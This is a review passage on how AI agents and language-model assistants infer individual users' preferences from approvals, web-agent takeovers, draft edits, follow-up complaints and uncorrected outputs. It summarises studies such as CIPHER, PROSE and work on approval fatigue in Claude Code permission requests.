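*Hedwig* (2026) describes software that learns an individual developer's limits from approvals and refusals. In a test, it learned from 20 decisions by each of three invented developers. The weight on risky kinds of change rose by 0.24 for the cautious developer and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one. Real developers probably apply their standards less consistently than invented ones.

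### Taking over in a web browser

Web agents allow something closer to a robot takeover, because the person can click and type in the same browser. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to do 20 tasks each with an agent. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the rest. On average, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in the set tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in their own. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what these averages imply.)

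Here the participants did give their reasons for stepping in. They did so to correct errors, get the agent out of a loop, or operate something on the page that the agent couldn't, such as a drop-down menu or a CAPTCHA. Takeovers for that last reason reveal a limit of the agent and nothing about the person's preferences.

The third reason was that the agent's actions didn't match their preferences, which they often hadn't mentioned. Someone might ask the agent to buy toothpaste and think of the brand only when they saw it choosing one, so their instructions alone would never have revealed the preference.

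Guo and colleagues also found four styles of supervision. Some people hardly ever intervened, some took over late and finished the task themselves, some alternated with the agent throughout, and some made brief corrections and then handed back control. Handing back control suggests that the person is content for the agent to continue from there, which a learner can't infer from someone who always finishes alone. The study had only 20 people, so the groups are small.

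Predicting these interventions was difficult. The best model that Guo and colleagues trained was correct on 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention. It found some interventions, but its F1 score for them, which accounts for both missed interventions and false alarms, was only 0.30 out of 1.

### Learning from the difference between draft and edit

Suppose an assistant summarises an article in paragraphs and the user turns them into bullet points. The assistant could learn to use bullet points next time. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, a method that learns such preferences by writing them down in words.

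Before each task, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier tasks and combines the preferences it inferred from them into one description. The assistant uses this description to write a draft, and the user edits it. If the changes are large enough, a language model compares the two versions and describes a preference that would explain the edit. If they are small, CIPHER treats the description it used as correct. The user can read and correct the descriptions.

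This is informal inverse planning, in which the language model proposes an explanation for the edit without calculating how likely the edit would be under other explanations.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER across 200 tasks, with the language model GPT-4 playing the user, and measured editing in tokens (words or parts of words). Compared with no learning, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Methods that learned a single preference for all kinds of documents produced worse summaries than no learning, because the simulated user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia articles and storytelling for news.

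In a small test with three people, edits to CIPHER's drafts totaled 211 tokens on average, compared with 98 when the assistant knew the right preference from the start. But the researchers had told these people which preference to apply, so the test didn't examine whether CIPHER could learn their own preferences.

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, object that the assistant's draft influences the user's final text. An unedited draft is also ambiguous, since it may match all of the user's preferences or just enough of them for the user to accept it. Their method, PROSE, learns from texts that the user wrote without a draft. It writes its own version of a text, compares the two and revises its description of the user's style until the versions match or it runs out of attempts. It then drops any part of the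 description that the user's other texts don't support. PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER, again with a simulated user. The drawback is that the user has to write the texts, which is the work they wanted the assistant to do.

### Real people edit less

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, checked whether such results hold with real people. They compared two simple methods of learning from edits against a baseline that did not learn. One method showed the language model the last five pairs of drafts and edits, and the other kept a written list of preferences. When GPT-4o played the user, both methods produced better drafts than the baseline after a single edit.

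With 30 real people, showing past edits brought no significant improvement. The written list brought a significant improvement, but only eight people used that version, and all of them seemed to have mainly cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou therefore didn't trust that result and concluded that neither method had helped. They used simplified methods and an older model, so newer systems might do better.

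The simulated user, GPT-4o, edited much more thoroughly than people did. When both edited summaries for young children, GPT-4o's versions averaged 157 tokens and people's averaged 88. People often cut text without rephrasing what was left, perhaps partly because the instructions told them not to take too long. How much they edited was also only weakly related to how suitable they had rated the draft (a correlation of −0.32). A learner that measures dissatisfaction by the amount of editing, as in Gao and colleagues' work, would therefore often get it wrong.

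If people stop editing as soon as the text is good enough, the edited version is better than the draft but may be far from what they would have written. A learner can allow for this by treating the edit as a comparison with the draft rather than as a demonstration. The same is true of physical corrections.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, interpreted the same edits in several ways. One version of their assistant treated the edited text as a demonstration and learned to reproduce it. Another learned only that the edited text was better than the draft. A third was penalized in proportion to the size of the edit, so it learned to avoid drafts that would need a lot of editing. They prove that each approach has different strengths, depending on the user and the data.

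Their solution is to train several versions and let new edits decide between them. After trying each version once, the software picks the one with the lowest score:

score = average editing so far − α × √(log of the task number ÷ times this version was used)

The second term favours versions that the software has rarely tried. Suppose α is 10 and this is the thirtieth task. One version has averaged 40 tokens of editing over 25 tasks, and another has averaged 45 over four. Their scores are 36.3 and 35.8, so the software tries the second again because its score is lower. In two writing tasks with simulated users, this combination did better than learning from any one kind of feedback. Since the choice depends on the amount of editing, a careless user could still lead the software to choose the wrong version.

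Some edits also shouldn't affect later drafts. If a user changes Tuesday to Thursday, they probably don't want every meeting on a Thursday. The email assistant in *DoubleAgents* (2025) therefore learns from changes to style and format, such as replacing "Best regards" with "Thanks", and ignores changes to content such as dates. This rule will sometimes discard a real preference, as when a user moves a meeting from Friday because they never want meetings on Fridays.

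### Complaints as training data

Chat users rarely edit an answer and more often send a follow-up message, such as "I asked for grams, not cups". The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on these messages. It gives the model the follow-up and measures how this changes the probability of each token in the original answer. In this example, "cups" becomes less likely. Training then moves the model's probabilities in the same direction when it hasn't been given the complaint. Training on real conversations this way improved the model's results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without harming its other abilities.

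Other researchers have found complaints less reliable. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) concludes that they help researchers understand users but are noisy as a learning signal. A user may complain because their request was unclear or because the model refused it. *WildReward* (2026), which used about 186,000 examples of feedback to train a model that scores answers, warns that users often object even when a refusal was correct. Treating every complaint as a penalty would therefore teach a model to give harmful answers.

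*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) is more favourable. It compares the revisions a model makes using the user's feedback with those it makes from the conversation alone, and argues that the feedback contains information the model can't find by itself. These conclusions are compatible because feedback that helps one user may not apply to others. For example, "I only have kitchen scales" is very useful for fixing a recipe, but a model that learned from it to avoid cups for everybody would annoy people who have no scales.

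A written complaint fits the view that a correction is a message, for the same reason a spoken instruction to a robot does. It can also explain why the person wants a change, which a physical push on the robot does not. But people who complain usually want the current task fixed, so they may not say whether the same applies next time.

Explanations can also show which part of an answer was at fault. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked people to mark the passages they liked or disliked and explain why. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, so each version differed from the last in a single passage. Training on comparisons between successive versions worked better than training on a choice between two whole answers or on a complete rewrite.

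### Outputs that nobody corrected

When people watch a robot without intervening, it is unclear whether they approve of what it is doing. A lack of intervention is even harder to interpret when an agent produces text, because the person may not have read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

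The approval rate can't separate these explanations. Suppose a user refuses every unwanted step they read about and approves everything else, including requests they don't read. They would approve 97% of steps if they read every request and 3% of the steps were unwanted. They would also approve 97% if they read only 30% of requests and 10% of the steps were unwanted, but then about 7% of the approved steps would be unwanted.

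Users' decisions to keep an agent's code are also ambiguous. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the saved code, users kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% when they wrote some of it themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better work or less checking. Code from the first kind of session also introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line, so keeping it didn't mean that users had examined it and found it safe.

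The timing of a reply can sometimes help show whether the user was satisfied. *UXBench* (2026) counts a reply that comes suspiciously soon after a long answer as a sign of dissatisfaction. This is better than counting the answer as approved, though the user may have replied quickly because they found what they needed in the first line.

Learners can make the opposite mistake with positive signals. Some systems learn from whether users copy an answer, and they might treat an uncopied answer as a bad one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may have no reason to copy anything, and that some answers are more likely to get feedback than others. People are more likely to copy a block of code than an explanation of how it works, even if they wanted the explanation.
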